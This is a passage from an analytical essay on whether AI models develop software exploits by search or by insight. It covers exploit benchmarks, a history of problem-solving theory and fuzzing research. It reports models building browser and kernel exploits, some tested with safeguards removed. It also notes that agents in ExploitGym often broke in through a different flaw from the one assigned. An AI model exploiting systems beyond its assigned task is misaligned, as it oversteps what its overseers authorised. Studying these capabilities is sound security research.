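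The coaching also had side effects, which make it an imperfect test of persistence. With coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives on half as many flaws as without it, partly because technical failures cut short about three times as many of its runs. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws, down from 18. But Cheng and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21 different flaws across both arms, so even the strongest model gained from extra attempts.

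Lee and Brumley also write that each step up the ladder took roughly ten times as many turns as the last, which they read as another sign of a limit on reasoning. Their own turn counts do not show such growth. On the flaws where Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically had its first primitives by turn 40, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and achieved code execution between turns 110 and 200. Two tenfold increases from turn 40 would lead to turn 4,000. Averaged over the runs that reached each stage, Mythos Preview reached the patched code after 63 turns, built its first primitive inside the sandbox after 139, and built its first one beyond the sandbox after 206. Fewer runs reached the higher stages, so these averages cover different sets of runs, but they suggest steps of roughly equal length.

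Even if the number of turns did rise tenfold with each step, that would fit the search view at least as well. Suppose a chain has three steps with ten options for each, and an attacker can test only the finished chain. A blind search then has 1,000 combinations to try, and each extra step multiplies that number by ten. If the attacker can test each step separately, 30 trials are enough, and each extra step adds only ten more. ExploitBench allows separate tests, because a model can submit each primitive once it is built. A search with good feedback should therefore take a steady number of turns per step, but so should a model with insight into which steps to take, so the turn counts do not favour either view.

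### Equal turns and unequal spending

Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than money or time because prices and speeds differ between companies for reasons unrelated to ability. But models with equal numbers of turns do not use equal amounts of computing, because a model can think briefly or at length within a turn. The amount of text per turn varied about threefold among the models they tested. A run of Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, against $51 for GPT-5.5, so the three runs of Mythos Preview at each flaw cost as much as 12 runs of GPT-5.5 would have. Price is only a rough guide to computing, though, since companies set their own margins.

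The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* puts GPT-5.5's cost in Codex at about a twelfth of Mythos Preview's and suggests that OpenAI could close the gap with more compute. ExploitBench does not settle this, because Lee and Brumley did not test budgets above 300 turns.

Three runs per flaw are also too few to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does. Each public model made 123 attempts across the 41 flaws in the main arm. With no code execution in any of them, a model's true average success rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.4%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Opus 4.6 occasionally succeeded against Firefox, but it would very probably have scored zero there in only three attempts.

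The harness also made a difference. Under the plain harness, GPT-5.5 showed every capability on one flaw except code execution, which it achieved in Codex for $17.80. Mythos Preview typically spent $43 on the same flaw, though it succeeded in all three runs. The public models' score of zero was therefore partly a result of how Lee and Brumley ran them, but one extra flaw does little to close a gap of 18.

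### Six hours per flaw

ExploitGym comes closer to a direct test of budget. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it. In the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off several standard defences and allowed two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15.

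Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 then had six hours per flaw. Opus 4.6 produced about 15 exploits within the first half hour and almost none afterwards. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after two hours, with no clear plateau. This supports the insight view better than anything in ExploitBench, because extra time barely helped the weaker model. It also shows that the stronger model's success depended on how much time it had.

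However, extra time does not help a run that has already ended. In the two-hour test, Opus 4.6's runs lasted 67 minutes on average, so many must have stopped before the time limit. Wang and colleagues also made only one attempt at each flaw, and they acknowledge that more attempts might raise the success rates. A model may stay with a failing approach during a longer run, but a new attempt can lead it to try a different one.

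When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with the standard defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on three. The other models failed on all of theirs. The added defences therefore widened the gap between strong and weak models, as the insight view predicts. Yet in the examples Wang and colleagues give, the agents got past the defences mostly with documented techniques, and one case involved some brute force. The weaker models may mostly have lacked the ability to choose the right technique for a particular flaw and make it work.

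The models' successes also overlapped less than one would expect if the models differed only in how much insight they had. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 12. GPT-5.5 also exploited 26 flaws that none of the other models did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use different strategies or patterns of reasoning, though with one attempt per flaw, some of the difference is bound to be chance.

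Agents also sometimes broke in through a different flaw from the one they had been told to use. This happened in 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210, and Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, it decided that the supplied flaw was hopeless and searched the program for another. A person who did this might seem insightful for questioning the task, but any good search also moves to another branch when one looks unpromising.

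### The plan that two experts rejected

Benchmark scores measure how far a model got but not how original its methods were. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, read Mythos Preview's transcripts one by one and compared the model to a "fairly competent" browser security researcher, according to The Decoder. In Bugcrowd's announcement, Brumley ranked it above most researchers who would attempt such a target but below the very best, especially those with deep V8 experience.

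In the most striking case, the model built a near-deterministic exploit on a plan that Lee and another expert, who wrote the original public exploit, had rejected as too complex. An exploit's reliability matters because attackers may get just one try. In a comment that Cheng and colleagues quote, Lee wrote that the model had executed the plan "cleanly and flawlessly".

Judging by the public record, this was a new technique, not just a new combination of known ones. The model apparently had to work out the plan without a description to copy, which is hard to explain as matching code against published recipes. But the experts already had the idea and doubted that anyone could make it work. The model's advantage over them was in carrying out a long and delicate plan, which Heelan and Ptacek would expect of a machine that does not tire. It would help to know whether Mythos Preview went more or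 less straight to this plan or tried many others first.

Brumley mentions two other cases. In one, the people who reported a flaw had not managed to exploit it on x86-64, the processor design in most desktop computers, and Mythos Preview wrote the first exploit that worked there. In the other, it reproduced a flaw that had no public exploit and that, according to The Decoder, human researchers had failed to crack for more than a year. Brumley takes this as proof that the model was not merely memorising. It does show the model had no finished public exploit to copy, but Lee and Brumley say that the models in general drew on familiar types of flaw and known ways of building primitives. So most of the 18 successes were probably new combinations of known techniques.

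### Scores since May 2026

Publicly released models have since moved well past the point where they stalled in May. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Opus 5. OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards that make the released version refuse such work. OpenAI does not say what the percentages measure. The research group Epoch AI keeps a chart of the benchmark's public leaderboard, which shows the average share of the 16 capabilities that each model demonstrates. On that measure, a perfect score would include code execution on every flaw.

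Models still fail on many of ExploitGym's flaws. Without a time limit, Astra exploited 42.4% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, while Mythos Preview exploited 157, or 17%, in two-hour runs. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 39.5%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. If the test conditions were similar, a model derived from GPT-5.5 outscored the later, general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. A lack of specialised training may partly explain what looked in May like a limit on GPT-5.5's reasoning.

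High scores on old flaws may also be misleading, because a model's training text can include published write-ups of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives this as the reason for a new test with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop from 100% is not necessarily due to memorisation. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain.

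OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low on the new test because of the 300-turn limit, and that it reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Budget therefore constrained that model, whether or not it constrained the public models in May. But the doubled score was still less than a third of Astra's, and Astra used far fewer output tokens. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a similar gap on a simulated network, which Astra broke into in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The insight view predicts that a stronger model will achieve more with fewer tokens, but a search that wastes fewer attempts would produce the same results.

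Models with freely downloadable weights have improved too. In May, GLM 5.1 built primitives inside V8's sandbox on only three flaws and never escaped it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox is a different target, so this does not show that GLM 5.3 could escape V8's sandbox. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards off, could also build exploits from Firefox patches, though fewer than Mythos Preview.

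Companies can train models directly for this kind of work. Lee and Brumley designed their automatic grader to also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever led to success. Bugcrowd already builds such training exercises for AI companies, including some that teach models to turn a crash into control of a program.

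## The view that insight is itself a form of search

Many of the results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym fit both previous views, because a model that wastes fewer attempts is hard to distinguish from one that has better ideas. On a third view, insight is a kind of search that tries fewer things because it chooses them better. There would then be no sharp difference between search and insight, and agents would differ only in how well they choose.

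### Problem solving as heuristic search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out the classic version of this view in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They say a problem consists of a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. If solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, nobody could do better than guess. But most problems have some pattern, and a problem solver is intelligent to the extent that it detects the pattern and uses it to decide what to try next. Newell and Simon call this heuristic search, after the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guide it.

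A person could solve the equation 5x + 3 = 2x + 9 by trying one number after another, but someone who knows algebra subtracts 2x from both sides, then 3, then divides by 3, and gets x = 2 without a wrong step. In their lecture, Newell and Simon treat even this as search, with only one branch at each step. In chess, some programs of the time grew search trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute much of a master's skill to recognition, since a master has stored about 50,000 patterns that suggest moves worth considering.

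The amount of searching is therefore not a measure of intelligence. An agent that finds an exploit in three attempts may know more than one that needs three thousand, but on this view both were searching. Newell and Simon doubted that computing power could make up for poor choices in chess, but it replaced judgement more successfully than they had expected. Computers later beat the best players largely by examining far more positions than any person could.

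### How judgement trades against computing

Suppose an exploit chain needs ten steps, the attacker has ten options at each step, and nothing shows whether a choice was right until the chain is complete. There are 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, possible sequences. An attacker whose judgement rules out seven of the ten options at each step has only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, left to try. Without that judgement, the attacker would need about 170,000 times as much computing power to try every sequence in the same time.

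How much computing judgement can replace depends on the length of the chain. If judgement narrows the options at each step from ten to three, then over 20 steps it replaces a 29-billion-fold increase in computing, approximately. But if the attacker can test each step separately, judgement only cuts a ten-step chain from at most 100 trials to 30.

Judgement also increases the benefit of extra computing. A million attempts can cover every six-step chain with ten options per step, or every 12-step chain if judgement cuts the options to three. Multiplying the budget by ten adds one step in the first case and two in the second. A model with good judgement should therefore show steady gains from larger budgets too, though Heelan took such gains as a sign that tokens were the limit on exploit development.

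The exchange fails when judgement discards the right option. An attacker who keeps it 95% of the time at each of ten steps has only a 60% chance of keeping the whole correct sequence. Otherwise, searching all 59,049 remaining sequences will fail, whereas a less selective attacker could still find the correct one eventually. If the right option was never among the original ten, both attackers will fail however long they search.

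### Campbell's blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave a related account of creative thought in 1960, arguing that people generate ideas by "blind variation" and then keep the ones that pass some test. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, explains that Campbell never required the ideas to be random. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the thinker does not know beforehand whether an idea is any good.

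Simonton makes blindness a matter of degree, using three numbers between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the thinker produces the idea at the outset, u how useful it turns out to be, and v how well the thinker knew its usefulness in advance. The idea is then "sighted", the opposite of blind, to the degree

s = p × u × v,

and creative to the degree

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

If an attacker thinks of a standard technique at once and knows that it will work, p, u and v are all 1, so the idea has a sightedness of 1 and a creativity of 0. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 has a sightedness of 0.045 and a creativity of about 0.41.

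By this measure, a long search is not evidence against creativity. GPT-5.2 found its possibly new approach to the hardest QuickJS task only after hours of trying, and creative ideas should often arrive this way. A plan that the solver tries immediately and knows will work scores lower. Researchers could estimate p for a language model by setting the same task many times and counting how often the idea appears early. They could estimate v by having the model predict whether each exploit will work before running it.

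*The Principle of Blind Variation* traces a thinker's guidance to earlier trial and error, since people base their expectations about what will work on what they remember succeeding before. This is almost literally true of a model that has practised exploits through reinforcement learning. What looks like insight when the model attacks a new target may partly result from searching it did in training.

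Critics object that Campbell's theory is either false or nearly empty. *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2010) points out that a biological mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful, whereas someone working on a problem is more likely to think of things that might solve it. If "blind" means only that the thinker cannot be sure of success, the theory covers almost all problem solving, and few people would disagree with it. Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides mostly accept the same facts and disagree about what to call them.

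Gabora (2013) objects to the second half of the theory, selection. Gabora argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards for judging the next, so the sketches were never judged against one another by the same standard. This is less of a problem for exploits, because the verifier's test of the finished exploit stays the same even though an agent may revise its plans as it learns about a program.

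### The mutilated chessboard

Thirty-two dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, will cover the 64 squares of a chessboard. Suppose someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

Anyone who starts placing dominoes faces an enormous number of arrangements, and each failure leaves open the possibility that another would have worked. Counting the black and white squares rules out every arrangement at once. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white, and 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The two removed corners have the same colour, because getting from one to the other takes seven steps across and seven up, and the colour changes at each of those 14 steps. If the corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain, so at most 30 dominoes fit. The same argument works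 on a board of any even size.

McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, posed the puzzle as a challenge for AI. The puzzle is easy to state in formal logic, but the counting argument is harder to express there, and McCarthy conjectured that the puzzle would be very difficult for proof programs. McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, later used it to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts found in neither the statement of the problem nor the general knowledge surrounding it. The colours fit this definition because the puzzle makes just as much sense on a plain grid.

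The challenge led to an informal contest for the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered one that does not mention colour. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying along it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. These leave an odd number of the second row's eight squares uncovered, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the third row, and so on. Adding the seven odd numbers gives an odd number of vertical dominoes. The same reasoning from left to right gives an odd number of horizontal ones. The total must therefore be even, which is impossible because covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

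McCarthy thought this proof was creative too. Winograd had got the idea from a film about teaching. In the film, a student started to count the dominoes sticking down from each row, but the teacher steered the student to the usual solution. Winograd wondered whether the student's idea would have worked.

McCarthy called only the proofs by computer search "genuinely non-creative". These programs encoded the board as a logical formula with 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each square and direction, and showed that no assignment of values satisfies it. One of them, by Mark Stickel, eventually needed only 5.3 seconds on a personal computer. Newell and Simon had thought that trying every arrangement would take "heavenly patience". For an ordinary chessboard, a faster machine and a good search program were enough to solve the problem without the idea.

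On larger boards they are not. Many programs of this kind rely on resolution, a standard proof method that combines two "or" statements into a third. For example, it infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The program keeps combining statements until it reaches a contradiction. Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution*, proved that on a board of 2n by 2n squares, the length of every resolution proof is at least 2 raised to some constant multiple of n, so it grows exponentially with the side of the board. Alekhnovich (2004), in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution*, also published a proof that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for this problem.

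This is a serious problem for the view that insight is just good choice. The limit applies to every resolution proof, so even a program that always chose the right statements to combine could not get round it without using some method of reasoning other than resolution.

*Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) shows how much difference that makes. On a 20-by-20 board, the modern solver Kissat produced a proof with more than 65 million clauses (the logician's term for these "or" statements). Bryant and colleagues introduced new variables that keep a running count across the board. Each domino that crosses from one column to the next counts as 1 or 2, depending on the colour of its left-hand square, and the variables record only the total's remainder after division by three. In this arithmetic 2 behaves like −1, so the count tracks the difference between the colours. It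 starts at 2, every column preserves it, and the last column contradicts it. These proofs stay under a million clauses for boards up to about 140 by 140, and the method works beyond 1,000 by 1,000.

The new variables let the program express more things briefly, which is enough to avoid the exponential growth. They add no facts about the board, since each is defined in terms of the old ones.

### Whether changing the representation is a different act

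Gestalt psychologists, who brought insight into the laboratory in the first half of the twentieth century, held that people explore a problem, get stuck, suddenly see it differently and then finish quickly. On this account, searching harder does not help someone who is stuck, because the problem as they picture it has no solution. The mutilated chessboard, for example, cannot be covered with dominoes, so the solver has to give up trying placements and consider what all the dominoes have in common.

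Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist who has studied insight for decades, sides with those who see insight as a special process. Ormerod and Ross group his account with others in which something in the environment activates related ideas in memory until a new concept emerges, and they contrast this group with accounts based on search. Winograd's proof, prompted by a remark in a film, seems to fit Ohlsson's account. In *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), Ohlsson also argues that Newell and Simon's search for general problem-solving strategies failed. *What makes an insight problem?* reports another argument for a special process, which is that Newell and Simon's approach explained many kinds of problem solving but made little progress on insight.

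That argument shows only that an explanation was missing, and *In Search of Insight* (1990) was already an exception. In it, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon applied the approach to people attempting the mutilated chessboard puzzle and argued that heuristics narrow the search for a solution. Their claim concerns how people come to see the puzzle differently, so it addresses the Gestalt objection directly.

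Newell and Simon had already suggested in 1976 that finding the colour argument may still involve search, but through possible representations rather than possible coverings. A solver might try counting by rows, then by diagonals, then by colours, and keep whichever helps. The contest for uncreative proofs showed that several of these would have worked. But Newell and Simon admitted that little work had been done on how anyone finds and compares representations.

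Computers can now do part of this automatically. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver (2021)* describes a solver that handles the mutilated chessboard without reformulating it. The solver uses binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent sets of possible solutions, and produces proofs in extended resolution, a proof system that allows new variables. According to Bryant and colleagues, solvers of this type handled boards of up to 128 by 128 squares. People still supplied important guidance, such as scanning the board column by column, but they did not have to supply the colour argument.

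The feeling of sudden discovery does not show whether representation change is special. Chess experts do better than non-experts on the mutilated chessboard problem, yet report a weaker "aha" experience. Ormerod and Ross recommend studying the feeling separately from the process that produces new discoveries, and the process is what matters for language models.

Simon's reply has its own weakness, because its defenders can always say that someone found a new way of thinking by searching at a higher level. That makes the claim as hard to refute, and as uninformative, as the loosest version of Campbell's. To give it content, defenders must specify what the alternatives were and how the searcher could tell that one was promising. This is possible for the chessboard, where there are only so many natural things to count. It is much harder for Rowhammer, where researchers had to stop treating memory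 as a list of numbers and consider it as physical cells that can disturb their neighbours. No search through a program's source code would have led to that idea, and it is difficult to say what list of alternatives would have included it.

### Searching, pruning and changing the space

The view that insight is a form of search is therefore right about more than its critics admit, but it combines three processes that are worth separating. A solver can search a fixed space, prune that space so there is less to search, or change the space by adding new concepts to it.

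The chessboard provides an example of pruning too. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019) accepted that automated methods struggle to discover the colour argument, and found another short argument that is easier to compute. It rules out patterns of dominoes that any covering could avoid. For example, two horizontal dominoes that fill a two-by-two block can always be replaced by two vertical ones, so a solver can ignore any arrangement containing the horizontal pair. The published proofs reached boards of 50 by 50, well beyond the size at which Kissat struggled. The line between search and insight is still somewhat blurred, because ordinary resolution does not permit this kind of pruning and someone had to extend the rules of proof to allow it.

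Whether an exploit involves pruning the original search space or changing it depends on where one draws that space's boundaries. Suppose the space is the public record at the end of the model's training. The seven function calls in Heelan's hardest task may then be very good pruning, since the functions already existed and the hard part was choosing and ordering them, unless the approach itself was new. Mythos Preview's near-deterministic V8 exploit went beyond the public record, but not beyond what two experts had already considered.

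A larger budget cannot easily show why a weaker model is stuck. After a few hundred failed attempts, the model may be searching a space that doesn't contain the solution, or it may only be pruning badly and need vastly more attempts. Mathematicians have proved how long the shortest resolution proof for the chessboard problem must be, but nobody has a comparable result for a language model attacking a browser.

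## What fuzzing shows about unguided search

A fuzzer tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs with no theory of what the program does or where its flaws might be, so its results show how much a search can achieve with very little judgement. Because runs are easy to repeat, researchers have measured how those results grow with computing power.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

The simplest fuzzers feed random data to a program and wait for a crash. Most random data fails the program's first check and never reaches the code behind it. Coverage-guided fuzzers deal with this by recording which parts of the code each input executes. They work in a loop:

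1. Take an input from a stored collection, which may begin with a single file.
2. Mutate it at random, for example by changing a few bytes or splicing in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and record the code it executes.
4. Keep the new input if it reached code that no earlier input had reached, and otherwise discard it.
5. Save any input that makes the program crash, then start again.

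The *Technical Details* documentation for AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, explains that the fuzzer adds new inputs to its collection without automatically replacing old ones. This lets it explore features of a file format that could never occur together in one file. In Campbell's terms, mutation is the blind variation and code coverage is the basis for selection.

AFL++ is based on AFL, a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, who demonstrated the method in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). Zalewski started AFL with a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test a program that decodes JPEG images. The program rejected the file. Within about a millisecond, AFL tried a value for the first byte that sent the program down a slightly different path, although the visible output stayed the same. AFL kept that file and almost immediately found the correct second byte in the same way. After about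 six hours on an eight-core computer and several hundred million runs of the decoder, it produced a valid image, which was blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL then mutated that image and quickly produced a wide variety of others.

AFL produced the JPEG files with no information about images. The decoder's checks already contained the format, and AFL recovered it one check at a time. Someone who saw only the finished files might still think their maker understood the format. An exploit that looks carefully designed is likewise poor evidence of insight unless one also knows how many attempts came before it and what feedback they produced.

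AFL succeeded because it could make progress in small steps. Guessing the first two bytes of a JPEG together could take 65,536 attempts, while guessing them one at a time takes at most 512. Zalewski warned that the method fails when a program checks a long value all at once, so he did not expect AFL to have as much luck inventing PNG images from a file containing only "hello". He gave the example of a 14-character password. If each character can take 256 values, there are about 5 × 10³³ possible passwords, and every wrong one sends the program down the same path. If the program instead behaved differently after each correct character, AFL would need at most 3,584 attempts.

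### The rising cost of new flaws

Fuzzing has found many bugs despite its lack of judgement. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that by 2020 Google had used it on over 25,000 machines to find about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects. They wanted to know what would happen if someone kept adding machines.

Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest group was 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. They fuzzed each of these for six hours and repeated the experiment four times. They also fuzzed 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, 20 times each, and ran AFL on six more programs for several days.

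They simulated the extra machines by rescaling time. Two machines can generate twice as many inputs per minute as one, so a flaw that took one machine an hour to find would take two machines half an hour. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so real machines would take longer.

Böhme and Falk's first finding is that more machines find the same flaws proportionally faster. With 512 machines, the crashes that one machine took almost six hours to produce would appear in under a minute. This result follows almost directly from how they rescaled the data.

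The second, more surprising finding is that an attacker has to multiply the number of machines to find each additional flaw in the same amount of time. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the machines added a roughly constant number of flaws, and a straight-line fit to this pattern explained more than 97% of the variation. Extra machines helped even less on some programs. In 45 minutes, 64 machines covered no more of the network analysis tool Wireshark than eight did.

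The explanation is that some flaws are far rarer than others. Suppose that one input in a thousand triggers the first flaw, one in ten thousand triggers the second, and each later flaw is ten times rarer than the last. If flaw i has probability pᵢ of appearing on any one input, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

This comes to 3.7 flaws after a million inputs, 4.7 after ten million and 5.7 after 100 million. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds one flaw, though it also finds all the earlier ones in a tenth of the time.

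The rule applies only when some flaws are rarer than others. If all the flaws were equally rare, a modest increase in machines could uncover most of them at once. If only one flaw remained and it was hard to find, doubling the machines would nearly double the chance of finding it.

In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example of the rule, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month. This result is more encouraging for defenders than Breunig's comparison with proof of work, because an attacker who spends somewhat more than a thorough defender should gain very little, at least if both search in the same way.

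But they may search differently, and a flaw that one fuzzer rarely finds can be easy for another to find. The fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann made this point in response to the results, noting that better mutations and feedback can cut the computing needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that follows the grammar of a file format can reach more code with a fraction of the computing.

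In the example above, a fuzzer that made every flaw 100 times more likely to appear would find about two more flaws, the same gain as from 100 times more machines. But a fuzzer that made the tenth flaw as easy to find as the first would speed up the search for that flaw as much as a billion times more machines would. Böhme and Falk conclude that when a fuzzer stops finding vulnerabilities, people should build a smarter one rather than simply add machines.

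### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, the program may be sound, or it may crash a minute later. The testing researchers Hamlet and Taylor argued that no amount of unsuccessful fuzzing justifies any confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) replied that ecologists had already solved a similar problem.

Böhme compares fuzzing to trapping insects in a rainforest, where an ecologist wants to know how many species the traps have missed. Each test input is a trapped insect, and the program's behaviour on that input, such as a path through the code or a particular crash, is its species. If the fuzzer has triggered many behaviours only once, there are probably many more that it has not triggered at all.

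The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. With 50 such behaviours in a million inputs, the chance is about 0.00005, so the fuzzer should need around 20,000 more inputs to find a new behaviour.

This works because exactly 50 of the million inputs showed a behaviour that none of the others showed. An input picked at random from the million therefore has a 50 in a million chance of being one of these. The next input is compared with a million others instead of 999,999, so its chance of showing something new should be about the same.

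Böhme tried the method while AFL fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, a widely used JPEG decoder. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had reached 447 paths exactly once, which gave an estimate of one new path every 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of paths reached exactly once had fallen to 95, which implied one new path every 15 minutes. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and libjpeg-turbo had never crashed.

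Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable early on. The formula Böhme used adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of paths seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, including 70 seen twice, and the estimated total was about 6,370, which was 18% above the estimate at the end of the week.

These methods make such errors partly because they assume fixed odds, while a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its odds whenever it keeps a new input. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes. The true figure was 83.3%, because AFL reached a large new part of the program that could not be predicted from its earlier discoveries.

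The estimates also cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and mutations. A discovery rate near zero shows that this fuzzer has little left to find, but a different kind of search may still find flaws in the same program.

### Reaching code without finding its flaw

FFmpeg, which many browsers and streaming services use to process video, shows how much a fuzzer can miss. *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) described the results of two years of continuous fuzzing by Google. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem, according to Anthropic figures reported by PiunikaWeb (2026).

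The flaw was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to, and uses a reserved number for parts that belong to none. Real video has only a few slices per frame. A malicious file could have so many that one received the reserved number, and the decoder would then write outside the memory it was allowed to use. The mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when someone reorganised the code in 2010.

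Coverage gives a fuzzer little help in finding a flaw like this. AFL keeps inputs that execute the same code substantially more often, but additional slices mostly repeat what earlier slices did. Nothing goes wrong until the numbers collide, so the fuzzer has much the same problem as with the 14-character password. Few if any of the five million executions can have come from a frame with enough slices to trigger the flaw.

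An agent that reads the source code can detect that the table holds 16-bit numbers while the slice counter is a 32-bit number, and check what happens when the counter gets too high. Carlini and colleagues see this as a qualitative difference between language models and earlier methods. It does differ from fuzzing, but it doesn't show that the model produced a new idea about security. Mismatched number sizes and writes outside permitted memory are familiar problems, so the flaw belongs at the lowest of the four levels of novelty. Human reviewers had missed it too, perhaps because nobody had asked the right question about that line. Carlini and colleagues also think the flaw would be hard to exploit, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

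FFmpeg is a single case, but *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) studied the relation between coverage and bugs more broadly. They ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, but only 235 distinct bugs remained after duplicates were removed.

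Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated. But Böhme and colleagues' rankings of the fuzzers by coverage and by bugs agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.49 after a day (1 would mean identical rankings). Among pairs of fuzzers that differed significantly on both measures, the fuzzer with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on 10% to 15% of programs.

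Böhme and colleagues suggest that executing a line of code is often not enough to expose a bug, because the program must also be in a particular state. They cite an experiment by Wei and others, who found more than half of their bugs in the last two-thirds of a run, while coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Many of those bugs were probably in code the fuzzer had already executed.

Part of the disagreement between the rankings may be noise, however, because bugs are so rare that luck has a large effect on which fuzzer finds the most. *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the test programs from the same study into random halves and checked how well a ranking on one half predicted the ranking on the other. Bug counts on one half only weakly predicted bug counts on the other, and coverage predicted them better. On a second benchmark, built for counting bugs, coverage predicted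 them about as well as bug counts did.

Coverage is therefore a better way to compare fuzzers than the 2022 study suggested. But in FFmpeg, covering the faulty line was not enough to expose the flaw.

### Fuzzers and agents on the same software

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, so the agents are searching code that Google's fuzzers have already tested. In 2018, Böhme put the output of OSS-Fuzz at about 10 trillion inputs a day for just over 50 projects.

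Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into these projects. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program executes. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the first two tiers and a handful in tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

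Larger scans have produced larger totals. Anthropic later used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model's own estimates put the total at 23,019 flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, but the number of real flaws may be lower.

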